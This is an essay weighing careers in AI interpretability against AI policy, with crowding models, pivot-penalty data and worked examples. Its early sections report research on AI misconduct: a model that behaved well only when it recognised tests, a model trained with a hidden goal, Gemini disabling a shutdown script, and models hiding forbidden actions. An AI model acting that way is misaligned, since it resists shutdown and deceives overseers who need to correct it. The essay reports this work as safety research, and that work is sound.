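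*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the best results, which came from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The usual tests found no harmful or deceptive behaviour, because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well during them. Researchers compared its activations (the numbers a model computes as it works) on two contrasting prompts to find a pattern associated with suspecting a test. When they subtracted this pattern, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. The subtraction itself might have caused some of the misbehaviour if the pattern also contained concepts related to bad conduct, though the DeepMind team doubts that this happened.

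In another experiment, which Nanda described to 80,000 Hours, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged several teams to discover it. Most succeeded. A team with an interpretability tool won, and its member in New York had finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast started work. However, the test was easier than the real task would be. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that the teams could search the model's training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents.

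Nanda is most confident about probes, which are simple statistical tests for whether a model's activations contain a particular concept, such as a harmful request. A probe costs so little that a company could run it on every conversation and use an expensive monitor only on the most suspicious 1 percent, which would cut the cost of monitoring about 100-fold. But few people have had a chance to try to fool such probes, so nobody knows how well they would withstand a determined attacker.

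Potts (2025) answers several general objections in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He disputes the claim that neural networks are too complex to understand, arguing that AI researchers built these systems and can inspect every part, while biologists study living things that nobody designed. He also disputes the claim that analysis never leads to better models, giving examples going back to 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of analysis to find a record-setting image classifier.

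Potts admits, though, that he has no success story for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. If Potts's livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on testing its behaviour in the near term and invest seriously in interpretability for later. He was writing in August 2025, before Anthropic published the Sonnet 4.5 result, which comes much closer to a success story.

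He also recommends that the field diversify away from AI safety, because it can contribute to linguistics, cognitive science and better models. The size of the field is harder to interpret because some of its researchers are there for the science. Their presence is evidence of scientific promise, which matters less to someone trying to prevent harm.

Commercial money should be discounted in the same way as evidence of a field's promise. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI held talks with the interpretability company Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership. Companies that spend their own money have good reason to find out whether a method works, but they may want it to improve their products, which can be profitable without making anyone safer.

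### The case that it is a fashion

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, describe more than a decade of methods that each caused excitement and then disappointed. For example, saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a model's decision. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values, so the maps can't have shown what the model had learned. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how one large language model did a single task, and their explanation worked less well when they slightly changed the format of the questions.

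Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that anyone can fully explain a leading AI model. The numbers that make up such a model fill terabytes, and a description short enough for a person to grasp would probably leave out the unusual cases, where many of the dangers lie. They think that interpretability attracts researchers who like tidy explanations, and that it gets more attention than its record deserves because Anthropic's leaders and some grantmakers favour it. They want it to receive fewer resources.

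Their argument against full explanations is convincing, but it doesn't rule out useful partial ones. Researchers revealed Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour by subtracting one pattern, though nobody fully understood the model. That result appeared after they wrote in May 2025 that the returns were "roughly nonexistent".

They prefer representation engineering, which finds and alters patterns across many neurons instead of explaining neurons one at a time. Hendrycks has used the method in his own research, so he has a stake in it. The method also counts as interpretability under the broad definition used here, because it examines and alters what happens inside a model. Much of their case is therefore against one way of doing interpretability.

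Nanda, who works in interpretability, supports the claim about fashion. He told 80,000 Hours that the field attracts people because the puzzle is appealing, its researchers publicise their work better than most people in AI safety, and it has better teaching materials. Newcomers can start with a free online notebook and little computing power.

These reasons are better evidence of overcrowding than the head count, because they would draw people into the field even if it were no more valuable than others. Some are related to value, though, since cheap experiments with quick results both attract newcomers and help them finish useful projects. The romance of understanding an alien mind is clearer evidence of overcrowding, because it adds more to the field's size than to its usefulness.

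### The pragmatic turn

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks, or work out part by part how they compute their answers. In December 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up on complete reverse-engineering. It was disappointed by the progress of such work, both its own and other people's, and now looks for whatever would most help make very advanced AI safe.

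The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are separate models trained to rewrite a network's activations as a short list of recognisable concepts. Researchers judged them by how accurately the concepts reproduced the original activations. The accuracy improved, but the team couldn't tell how much that mattered, and it learned more by trying the tool on practical tasks. For instance, it had expected detectors built from these concepts to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly didn't. The tool was good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler methods usually worked better when researchers knew what they wanted to find. The team concluded that the method deserved less effort than the field was giving it.

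The team now typically starts a project by choosing a goal for future AI systems, such as stopping them from behaving differently during tests. It then finds a measurable task on a current model that would show progress towards that goal, and tries the easiest methods first. If an exploratory project shows no promise after about two weeks, the team usually drops it.

In one investigation, Google's Gemini model sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The team expected to need interpretability tools, but began by reading the model's written reasoning. Gemini seemed confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown came first. When the researchers told it plainly that shutdown took priority, it always complied, and they ended the project there.

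The team's claim that interpretability skills transfer to neglected problems rests mainly on cases like this. These skills include altering a model's internals, investigating one strange behaviour in depth and testing several rival explanations. But the evidence comes from an unusually capable team with access to Google's models, and nobody has compared interpretability researchers with other safety researchers on the same problems. The claim is most plausible for closely related work, such as auditing models before release, and these cases give no evidence that the same skills would help someone advise a legislator.

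Although the DeepMind team has changed direction, it finds it "pretty hard to tell" whether too many people work on ambitious reverse-engineering. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100 to 200 FTEs work on it. The DeepMind team has the impression that most interpretability researchers prefer curiosity-driven science, so it thinks the next one should lean towards practical tasks. The team also thinks that making a large difference is much easier in newer topics, such as models that reason at length before answering, than in sparse autoencoders.

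One commenter on the post objected that researchers can seldom say in advance how a major discovery will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have done so. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum critique, adds that projects required to beat simpler methods on a task will survive by doing so, even if they produce no understanding. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, and its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. But the team argues that the next researcher should do something else because so many already prefer such work. That was a reasonable guess in 2025, but it becomes less reasonable as more teams follow DeepMind's example.

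### Reassessments in 2026

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that another leading team, Anthropic's, has moved from trying to understand models fully to research that should help safety work within about 18 months. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, so their writing may reveal less about what they are doing. Anthropic also needs to explain incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

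The value of one more person doing reverse-engineering depends on why the others left. Suppose 150 people were working on it and half of them leave. If they leave because they learned that it was half as promising as they had thought, the next person's marginal value stays the same, since both the promise and the head count have halved. If they leave because urgent work appeared elsewhere, the promise is unchanged and the next person's marginal value doubles. DeepMind's team left mostly out of disappointment. The reasons Lindsey gives have more to do with urgent work elsewhere, so Anthropic's change is weaker evidence against reverse-engineering and may even have made an additional researcher there more valuable.

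In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) note growing concern that much interpretability research has had no practical effect. They blame the standards for judging research more than the methods, and propose asking whether a finding helps someone outside the field make a concrete decision. They still want exploratory research to continue.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire has argued that reverse-engineering neural networks looks much more promising than most people thought. Researchers had believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, partly because of a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that they misread this evidence. The neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review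 article in *Media Monitor* (2026).

In a preliminary estimate, Cammarata puts the share of neurons with one main job at about 90 percent in one modern language model, with only 2 to 4 percent still unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, but it used weaker tools on an older model. He warns that the exact percentages depend on what counts as one job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper that followed the essay in November, found that neurons' activity is predictable and that short descriptions can capture what they do.

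*Media Monitor* reports that Potts thought the essay was little more than a hunch, and that Nanda found it interesting but not a reason to change the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work. His figure and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be roughly right, because someone might know the main function of nearly every neuron and still have little idea how millions of them combine to produce a decision. Cammarata agrees that how they combine is an open question.

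If Cammarata is right, reverse-engineering has a large new supply of manageable problems, and a newcomer is worth more than you would expect from the number of people already in the field. But he also expects researchers to run such experiments with large numbers of AI agents. The agents may therefore do much of this work, and people may contribute most by working out how neurons combine.

Newcomers are still producing useful work. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an Anthropic fellowship project that improved a tool for reading the concepts in a model's middle layers. Anthropic had introduced the tool only recently, and the project built on an improvement that other researchers had already published. But several groups were refining the tool so quickly that someone else might well have made a similar improvement soon afterwards.

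### Three claims about interpretability

Critics of interpretability could mean that the field has little value, that one more researcher would add little, or that the next researcher should work on a different problem within the field. Evidence for one claim is often poor evidence for the others.

Suppose 100 interpretability researchers work on reverse-engineering and 20 on practical safety tasks. Both areas have a promise of 100, and returns are logarithmic. By the formula for impact, the field does about 760 units of good in total. The next worker would add 1 unit in reverse-engineering and 5 in practical tasks. A newcomer as likely as existing researchers to choose each area would add 1.7 units on average, so a job worth 3 units elsewhere would be better. But a newcomer set on practical tasks should stay in the field, because 5 units is more than the other job would add.

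Hendrycks and Hiscott come closest to saying that the field has little value, but they criticise attempts to explain models neuron by neuron. If they are right, researchers have a reason to avoid that work even when few people are doing it. Their argument is a much weaker reason to avoid probes or methods like the one that exposed Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour.

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had gone from seeing a small chance of an enormous success in interpretability to a high chance of a moderate one, and that he didn't think the expected value of entering the field had fallen substantially. But he thinks someone equally suited to several areas should probably choose a less popular one, such as preventing AI systems from doing harm even if they try to. For people unusually well suited to interpretability, the loss from working on something else could outweigh the gain from choosing a less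 crowded area. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* mainly advises choosing a different problem within the field, advice that would be just as relevant if interpretability had half as many people.

Our applicant can therefore accept most of the criticism and still take the research post if it involves auditing new models, but they have good reason to look elsewhere if it involves making sparse autoencoders slightly more accurate.

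### Does policy have few technical people for a good reason?

In the 2025 count, policy as a whole has more people than interpretability, so any neglect must be in particular offices or kinds of work. Technical people may avoid these jobs because officials are hard to influence, or they may never have seriously considered taking one.

Technology companies' lobbying is evidence that officials can be influenced. These companies know a lot about how laws get made, and they would be unlikely to spend millions of dollars on lobbying every quarter if they thought legislators never changed their minds. This doesn't prove that a lone adviser can achieve the same, since lobbyists bring contacts, campaign money and jobs in a legislator's district. Some of the spending may also only cancel out what rivals spend. But the lobbying still counts against the idea that policy attracts few technical people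 because nobody can affect it.

The policy field may also be small for reasons unrelated to its value. Nanda observed that people often consider only the fields others talk about, and someone who learns about AI safety by writing code will mostly meet people who write code. Research fellowships in AI safety take several times as many people as policy fellowships. Government posts may require a particular citizenship, and they usually pay far less than AI companies. None of these reasons implies that an adviser would achieve little. The shortage of policy fellowships is weaker evidence that the field's size is unrelated to its value, though, because funders may have found that graduates of these fellowships struggled to get jobs where anyone used their advice.

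Counting vacancies could help separate the explanations. If many offices had advertised for an AI specialist and failed to find a qualified one, applicants would be scarce, and a technical person who applied could add a lot. If hardly any had advertised, most might not want the advice or have the money to pay for it. No such count seems to exist, but an applicant can ask a dozen offices in an afternoon whether they have advertised and whether they filled the job.

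An applicant with an offer knows the office wants a specialist enough to pay for one, which rules out some of the worst reasons the post might have been empty. The office might still want an expert mainly for show. The applicant could ask why it created the job now, which decisions the specialist would work on in the first six months, and what happened the last time a staff member disagreed with the legislator on a technical question.

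## Changing fields and being replaceable

Crowding determines what an average entrant would add to a field. A particular person may be far better at one job than at another, or may have to give up years of experience to change fields. If they turn a job down, somebody else may do the work almost as well. Any of these can matter as much as a fourfold difference in how many people already work in a field.

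### The pivot penalty

Experienced researchers usually do less well when they move to a new topic. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured the loss in 25.8 million scientific papers and 1.7 million patents. For each paper, they compared the journals it cited with those the same researcher had cited before. If p and q are the lists of shares going to each journal, the size of the move is

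distance = 1 − (p · q) ÷ (|p| × |q|).

The distance is 0 if the mix of journals has not changed and 1 if the two lists have no journal in common. A researcher who used to cite two journals equally and now cites only one of them has moved by 0.29. For patents, Hill and colleagues used technology classes instead of journals.

A paper counted as high-impact if it was among the most-cited 5 percent in its field and year. Of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4 percent were high-impact, compared with 2.2 percent of those furthest away. The decline holds across fields and career stages. It also appears among papers by the same person, so it isn't just that weaker researchers move more often.

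People may move because their old work was going badly, which would make moving look more harmful than it is. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at events outside researchers' control. Covid-19 drew people from many subjects into research on the virus. Papers on Covid were cited unusually often, but those by researchers from distant fields did worse than those by researchers who already worked on something similar. Retractions of published papers pushed some researchers away from topics they had been building on, and their later work suffered too.

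A fall from 7.4 to 2.2 percent is a factor of about 3.4. If returns are logarithmic, moving to a field 3.4 times smaller would offset that penalty. With a returns exponent of 0.5, the new field would have to be 11 times smaller. Suppose an experienced policy researcher considers moving to interpretability, which had a quarter as many people in the 2025 count. Under logarithmic returns, the smaller field would give a fourfold advantage, slightly more than the penalty. With an exponent of 0.5, the advantage would be only twofold, and the researcher would do about 40 percent less good than by staying.

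The factor of 3.4 compares the smallest moves with the largest, so most people who change topics would lose less. The loss should also shrink with time, because a researcher's later papers on the new topic are no longer far from their earlier work. Someone who did 30 percent as well as before for three years and then fully recovered would lose about two years' worth of work, or a tenth of a 20-year career. But if the next three years decide how safe AI is, they would lose 70 percent of what they could have contributed in that time.

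Citations are also a doubtful measure of what is lost. If experts ignore a good paper because they have never heard of its author, the research is no worse, though it may still do little good. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an economist who reviewed an earlier version of the study thought that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain part of the result. The reviewer also wanted more attention to the benefits of moving, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields. Journals can mislead because a researcher who keeps the same topic but starts citing a newly founded journal will appear to have moved.

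All these moves were from one research topic to another. Someone who leaves research to advise a legislator can use less of their existing skills and contacts, which could make the loss larger. But technical knowledge that is common in a research group may be rare in the legislator's office. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is greater.

### Changing direction early

Beginners have less to lose by changing fields. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied all 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at a large research university between 2013 and 2023. About 38 percent of applicants wanted to study a different subject from their last degree. Allowing for grades, test scores and other differences, an average-sized change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 15 percent. An undergraduate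 grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale would have had the same effect.

Those who got in took longer to finish. At any given time, a student who had made an average-sized change was about 11 percent less likely to graduate than one who hadn't changed, though the true figure could be from 1 to 19 percent. Xiang and colleagues found no clear difference in how many papers the students published or how often others cited them. The university had already turned away most applicants, so the students who changed subject may have been unusually promising in ways that grades don't capture. Even so, a delay of this size is small compared with the gain from entering a field where the next worker is worth two or four times as much.

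A recommendation from someone who had published in the new subject reduced the admissions penalty by roughly three-quarters. The estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance on the study's main measure of distance, but it was clearer on the other two. For our applicant, a month's work with a policy specialist who could then recommend them might help more than another course.

### Personal fit

Personal fit is how well a particular person would do a particular job. Let f be someone's productivity compared with the average worker in a field. Their marginal value is then

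f × k ÷ N^e.

Under logarithmic returns, someone twice as productive as average can join a field with twice as many people and do as much good as an average worker in the smaller one. With an exponent of 0.5, the field can be four times as large, which is the difference in size between non-technical safety work and interpretability in the 2025 count.

Differences of this size are common in research. The Soviet émigrés, for example, published almost four times as many papers each as American mathematicians. Small differences in ability can also have large consequences in policy if one adviser is just persuasive enough to change a close decision and another isn't.

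It is hard to know f before starting. MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, checked how well its applications had predicted the ratings that mentors later gave its fellows. In *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, everything MATS had recorded about applicants explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts. A summary of the same analysis (MATS, 2026) reports that scores on a coding test helped predict who got in but had almost no relationship with the ratings. In programmes that train doctors as scientists, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found that no information about applicants predicted their later performance, even when they compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth.

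These results make selection look worse than it is, because only successful applicants' later performance can be measured. A test might reliably identify people who can't code at all and still fail to rank those who can. The mentors' ratings are also imperfect. Mentors who rated a fellow highly on research skill tended to rate them highly on knowledge of AI safety and commitment to it too, which suggests that one overall impression influenced all the scores.

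An applicant's own guess is unlikely to be much better, so they should be skeptical of large estimates. Suppose someone thinks they would be four times as good at research as at policy. If only a quarter of the variation in such guesses reflects real differences, and people are on average equally good at both, their best estimate is 4^0.25, or about 1.4 times as good. That is not enough to offset a twofold difference in crowding.

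Trying the work gives better evidence. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Some employers told him they would like four-week trials for assessing candidates. Others said that even three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Our applicant could therefore learn in a few weeks whether they hate drafting memos, but not whether they would become an excellent researcher.

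### Comparative advantage

The best person for a job may still do more good in another one. Suppose there is one research post and one policy post, and Maya and Tom would do the following amounts of good in each.

| | Research post | Policy post |
|---|---|---|
| Maya | 10 | 8 |
| Tom | 6 | 2 |

Maya would do either job better than Tom, so she has an absolute advantage in both. If she takes the research post, where she does best, Tom has to take the policy post and they do 12 units of good together. If they swap, they do 14. Maya has a comparative advantage in policy because she is only 1.25 times as good at research as at policy, while Tom is three times as good at research.

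The swap is better only because each job has room for one person. If Maya and Tom could both do research without getting in each other's way, they would produce 16 units, and neither should go into policy. But if crowding halved the value of the second researcher's work, they would produce 13 units in research, so Maya should take the policy post after all.

As with Shapley values, none of this helps if Tom has already signed a contract for the policy post. An applicant can't compare themselves with everybody in AI safety, but they can ask which of their skills is unusual among the people likely to apply. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) mentions unpublished evidence that policy organisations badly need people who combine technical understanding with knowledge of policy. An ordinary programmer who enjoys negotiating may therefore have a comparative advantage in policy, even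 if they program better than they negotiate.

### What would happen if you declined

Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the same work if you didn't. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagines a doctor called Sophie who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she declined, the charity would hire someone else, who might save nine. By taking the job, she saves one extra life a week. MacAskill uses this as one of four arguments that graduates could often do more good by earning a high salary and donating most of it.

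Sophie's replacement in the example is nearly as good as she is, but for a typical charity job, MacAskill guessed that half the benefit would happen anyway. He also admitted in a footnote that replacement could be considerably more complicated.

The doctor whom Sophie displaces can still save lives elsewhere. If that doctor goes to a clinic that would otherwise have had no doctor, and saves seven lives a week there, Sophie's decision saves 10 − 9 + 7 = 8 lives a week. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, pointed out that the displaced person may displace someone else in turn, so the full effect is the sum over a chain of jobs. In the next example, you take a post that Ben would have had, Ben takes Carla's, and Carla takes Dev's.

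| Post | Good done if you accept | Good done if you decline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company research team | You: 10 | Ben: 9 | 1 |
| University group | Ben: 7 | Carla: 6 | 1 |
| Start-up | Carla: 5 | Dev: 4 | 1 |

If Dev then leaves AI safety and does no good elsewhere, your decision adds 3 units. If the start-up would have found nobody without Carla, the last difference is 5 instead of 1, and you add 7. The result depends heavily on where the chain ends, which is the part an applicant knows least about.

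An employer may also prefer an empty post to a weak candidate. If V is the good you would do, V′ the good the next candidate would do, and p the chance that the employer would hire nobody, then taking the job adds

V − (1 − p) × V′,

before counting anything the displaced candidate does elsewhere. With V at 10, V′ at 9 and a 30 percent chance of an empty post, you add 3.7 units instead of 1. You should subtract a little if the employer would have spent your salary on something else useful.

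80,000 Hours promoted the replaceability argument in its early years and later retreated from it. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) recommends asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire you. It adds that someone with good personal fit is probably not very replaceable, and that nobody should be confident that replaceability makes a job low-impact without a much more detailed analysis. However, a superb candidate is still easy to replace if several other superb candidates apply for the same job.

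Crowding determines how much extra work in a field is worth, and replaceability determines how much extra work a newcomer adds. Suppose one more full-time researcher would add 5 units of value to interpretability, and the next candidate for a post would do 90 percent as much work as you. If you take the post, you add a tenth of a researcher's work, worth 0.5 units. If the next candidate then fills a post in the same field that would have stayed empty, you have in effect added a whole researcher, worth 5 units.

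Our applicant has to do this for both offers. Suppose they would do 10 units of good in the research post, where the next candidate would do 9. In the legislator's office, which would otherwise hire nobody, they would do 6. If the next researcher would do nothing useful elsewhere, taking the research post adds only 1 unit, so the office is the better choice. If the next researcher would find other work worth 7 units, taking the research post adds 8, so the research post is better. The applicant can't tell which of these is true just from knowing how many people work in each field.

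### Applicants and places

Policy has fewer applicants than technical research, but it also has fewer places. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives figures for its summer 2026 fellowship, which had 2,203 applicants and made 126 offers. The table shows three of the fellowship's five tracks. Applicants could choose more than one track, so some people appear in several rows.

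| Track | Applicants | Offers | Applicants per offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | 1,683 | 107 | 16 |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 19 |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 26 |

Someone who chose policy to avoid competition would have faced more of it. But having many applicants doesn't show that the successful ones are easy to replace, since that depends on how many could do the work. If 300 people apply for two places and only two are good enough, neither displaces anyone, whereas both successful applicants would be easy to replace if 30 applied and 20 were good enough.

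MATS seems closer to the second case. Its mentors ranked 189 applicants as people they might take, and 63 of them went on a waiting list. So a fellow who turned down an offer would usually have made room for someone a mentor already wanted. MATS also considers fine distinctions among the strongest applicants largely guesswork, so the first person on the waiting list may have been just as good. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a 2026 forum post, calls such people "near misses" and argues that programmes should pass them on to one another.

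Other programmes struggle to fill their places. Żurek found that many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, yet many also take fewer people than they have room for. At least a few of the 15 to 20 governance fellowships she identified had also left places empty. Operations posts can attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. If someone meets the standard for one of these positions, nearly all of their work is work that would not otherwise have been done, however many others applied.

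This may be the programmes' own fault. If selection is as unreliable as the MATS results suggest, some people rejected from half-empty fellowships would have done well. Żurek makes a similar point. This means that a rejection from one programme is weak evidence of poor fit.

Applicants for policy jobs have less information to guide them. Żurek found almost no public information about what policy organisations need, and the most thorough post on the subject is from 2023. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* lists operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and policy engagement professionals among the roles most in demand. GovAI has a reason to stress this demand because it trains people for such roles. But its list doesn't include policy researchers, who already outnumber advocates by more than three to one in the United States.

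### Too few mentors

A field can have both too many junior researchers and too few senior ones. Teichman's interviewees described this in technical AI safety. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, so organisations with the money to grow still hire only people who need little help.

Suppose a field has 20 senior researchers and 100 juniors. A senior does 5 units of good a year through their own research and can supervise four juniors. A supervised junior does 2 units a year, while an unsupervised one does only 0.2 because they mostly pick unproductive questions. The seniors can supervise 80 juniors, which leaves 20 unsupervised.

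- One more junior adds 0.2 units a year.
- One more senior adds 5 units of their own and raises four juniors from 0.2 to 2, for a total of 12.2.
- A research manager who supervises four juniors but does no research adds 7.2.

The senior is worth 61 times as much as the junior, although each would add one person to the field. If there were only 60 juniors, another junior would add 2 units and another senior only 5, because some mentors would already have time to spare. Dividing by N misses these differences because it treats everyone as the average worker.

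Żurek encourages some would-be researchers to consider management because of the research manager's 7.2 units, and she notes that a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. But the field can't simply hire the experienced people it lacks. When one safety organisation recruits a mentor from another, the total doesn't change, because four juniors gain a supervisor and four others lose theirs. Recruits from outside add to the total, but experienced people have the most to lose from changing topic. Employers looking for senior operations staff often have to choose between juniors who care about AI safety and experienced managers who don't.

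Most future mentors will also come from today's juniors. If a junior researcher has a one in four chance of becoming a senior one after five years, and the shortage lasts, they can expect to add about 3 units a year from then on, compared with 0.2 now. That chance is probably much lower for someone who never gets a mentor, so it makes sense for a beginner to ask who would supervise them, how many other people that person supervises, and whether the last few juniors now work independently.

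AI may make the shortage worse. Teichman's interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. They also found that senior engineers got more out of AI tools because they noticed badly designed code, while juniors tended to accept it and create problems that someone else had to fix. But a junior who can judge AI-written work needs less supervision and could be worth hiring even where mentors have no time.

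Policy has a related bottleneck, although Teichman interviewed fewer people about it. Many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make rules, and they can't learn most of this from reading. His interviewees thought working inside a real policy process was far more useful than writing a policy paper alone.

The legislator's office could give our applicant that experience if someone there has time to teach them. A chief of staff who has spent 15 years passing bills would be a good mentor even without knowing anything about AI, because the applicant already knows the technical side. If the chief of staff is too busy, the applicant will start slowly, like any first specialist who has to learn alone.

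## A worked comparison and the conditions for trusting it

Suppose Lena, an experienced interpretability researcher, is thinking of becoming the sixth specialist in the conditions that governments write into contracts when they buy AI systems, a small area of AI policy. She wants to know the ratio of the good she would do there to the good she does now. If it is above 1, she should move.

| Step | Where the number comes from | Result if the returns exponent is 0.5 | Result if it is 1 |
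|---|---|---|---|
| Compare 122 researchers with 5 specialists | Measured, roughly | 4.9 | 24 |
| Divide by 3.4 for the cost of changing fields | Borrowed from studies of scientific papers | 1.45 | 7.2 |
| Halve, in case nobody can achieve anything in the area | Assumed | 0.73 | 3.6 |

Only the head counts are measurements. The 3.4 comes from researchers who changed topics, not from researchers who became policy specialists, and the two exponents come from models and other fields. Lena made up the one-in-two chance that the area is small because the work is hopeless. She also assumed, without writing it down, that the two areas would be equally valuable if they were the same size.

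The result runs from 0.73 to 3.6, so the exponent decides whether she should move. She breaks even when the advantage from crowding equals the other two adjustments combined:

24.4^e = 3.4 × 2, so e = ln 6.8 ÷ ln 24.4 = 0.60.

The existing evidence can't show which side of 0.6 the true exponent is on. The other inputs can also change the answer.

| Change to one input | Result if the exponent is 0.5 | Result if it is 1 |
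|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 3.6 |
| Interpretability has 300 people | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| The policy area has 25 people | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Lena recovers fully after three years of a 20-year career | 2.2 | 11 |
| The chance of achieving anything is one in ten | 0.15 | 0.72 |

If there are 300 interpretability researchers, or if Lena has a long career in which to recover, she should move to policy, whichever exponent is right. If 25 people already work in the policy area, she should stay in interpretability. A good first step is to find out whether the area has five people or 25, which would probably take her a day or two.

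### Relative importance

Lena's unwritten assumption about the relative importance of the two areas matters more than any of these. Relative importance is the good one more person would do in policy divided by the good they would do in interpretability, if both areas had the same number of people. The final result is 0.73 to 3.6 times this ratio. Lena should stay if the ratio is below 0.28, even under logarithmic returns, and move if it is above 1.4, even with an exponent of 0.5. The exponent affects the decision only when the ratio is between those values.

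A policy area with five specialists probably falls below that range. Suppose AI policy as a whole is as important as interpretability, and contract conditions account for 1 percent of it. Under logarithmic returns, the value of moving relative to staying falls from 3.6 to 0.036, so Lena would do about 28 times as much good by staying. If crowding were the only factor, the area would need to be about 4 percent as important as interpretability for moving to do as much good as staying. Including what Lena would lose by changing fields and the chance of failure raises that threshold to 28 percent.

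The choice of exponent changes the result fivefold, and the loss from changing fields changes it by at most a factor of 3.4. Reasonable people could put the relative importance of contract conditions anywhere from 0.01 to 1, a hundredfold range. Lena should therefore spend more time finding out what better contracts would achieve than refining her estimate of the exponent.

### How to check the estimate

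The head counts should include everyone who could do the work Lena would do. She could ask each of the five specialists, "If you had been ill, who would have done your last project?" If they name university lawyers or a consumer group, those people belong in the count. She should also ask who used to work on the subject and why they stopped.

Counting both fields the same way can still give an inaccurate ratio. A search for AI safety organisations might find half of all interpretability researchers but only a fifth of the people who work on government contracts, many of whom are civil servants. The true numbers would then be 244 and 25, and the ratio would be about 10 instead of 24.

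Lena needs an exponent because she doesn't know what the next person would add in each area. She can estimate this more directly by comparing what the last three hires achieved in their first year with what earlier hires achieved in theirs. If the newest contract specialists did about as well as the first ones, returns are barely diminishing at the area's present size, and she can use their results to estimate her own. But three people are a very small sample, and if the work succeeds only once enough people are doing it, the latest hires may seem to have added nothing even when one more person would be enough.

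Both estimates also have to measure the same kind of good. An interpretability team might count tools that developers use, and a policy group might count contracts it has changed. Lena could ask several people who know both areas how many changed contracts they would give up for one such tool. If one says 2 and another says 50, the relative importance of tools and contracts is uncertain by a factor of 25, and a more careful head count won't help much.

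Small areas can also change size before a newcomer becomes useful. One new organisation with ten staff would raise the number of contract specialists from five to 15, and Lena's result would fall to between 0.42 and 1.2. Interpretability is unlikely to change as much, since ten more people would enlarge it by 8 percent. Lena can ask funders which grants they expect to make in the next year and existing groups how many people they plan to hire.

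Finally, the estimate assumes that nobody else reacts to Lena's choice. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* calls this the "single-player" approach and describes it as reasonable when other people won't respond, but misleading in a community whose members share aims and watch what the others do. The easiest check is to ask each employer what it would do without her. Suppose her present employer would replace her with someone 90 percent as good, who would otherwise have done nothing useful. The loss from leaving would then be 0.1 units instead of 1, and moving would be better even at the lowest result, 0.73. If the policy employer could also find someone 90 percent as good, Lena would add only 0.07 to 0.36 units there, and staying would again be better at the low end.

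An estimate that passes all these checks can be useful even if it's rough. The checks are easiest to pass when the two options are similar, such as two interpretability teams that study the same models. Both teams' work has the same kind of benefit, the same people could do either job, and changing jobs is easy. Lena's choice is harder because she is comparing a large research field with a tiny policy area.

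### Common errors in rough estimates

Lena could make the policy area look much better by defining it more broadly, even if she would still draft the same contracts. Suppose she changes the definition from contract conditions to "making sure that governments use AI wisely", which is 1,000 times as important. If hardly anyone works on the parts she has added, the head count stays about the same. Even if she cautiously divides by 100, using the rule of thumb that tractability varies at most a hundredfold between problems, the area now looks ten times as good as before.

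The rule of thumb fails here because nobody has a plan for most of what she added. Broad areas with vague goals get this advantage even when nobody intends to cheat, because a natural description of success often includes outcomes no one knows how to achieve. Lena can avoid the error by defining the area as the work she would do and asking how much good it could do. A broader definition makes sense only if working on several parts together achieves more than working on each separately.

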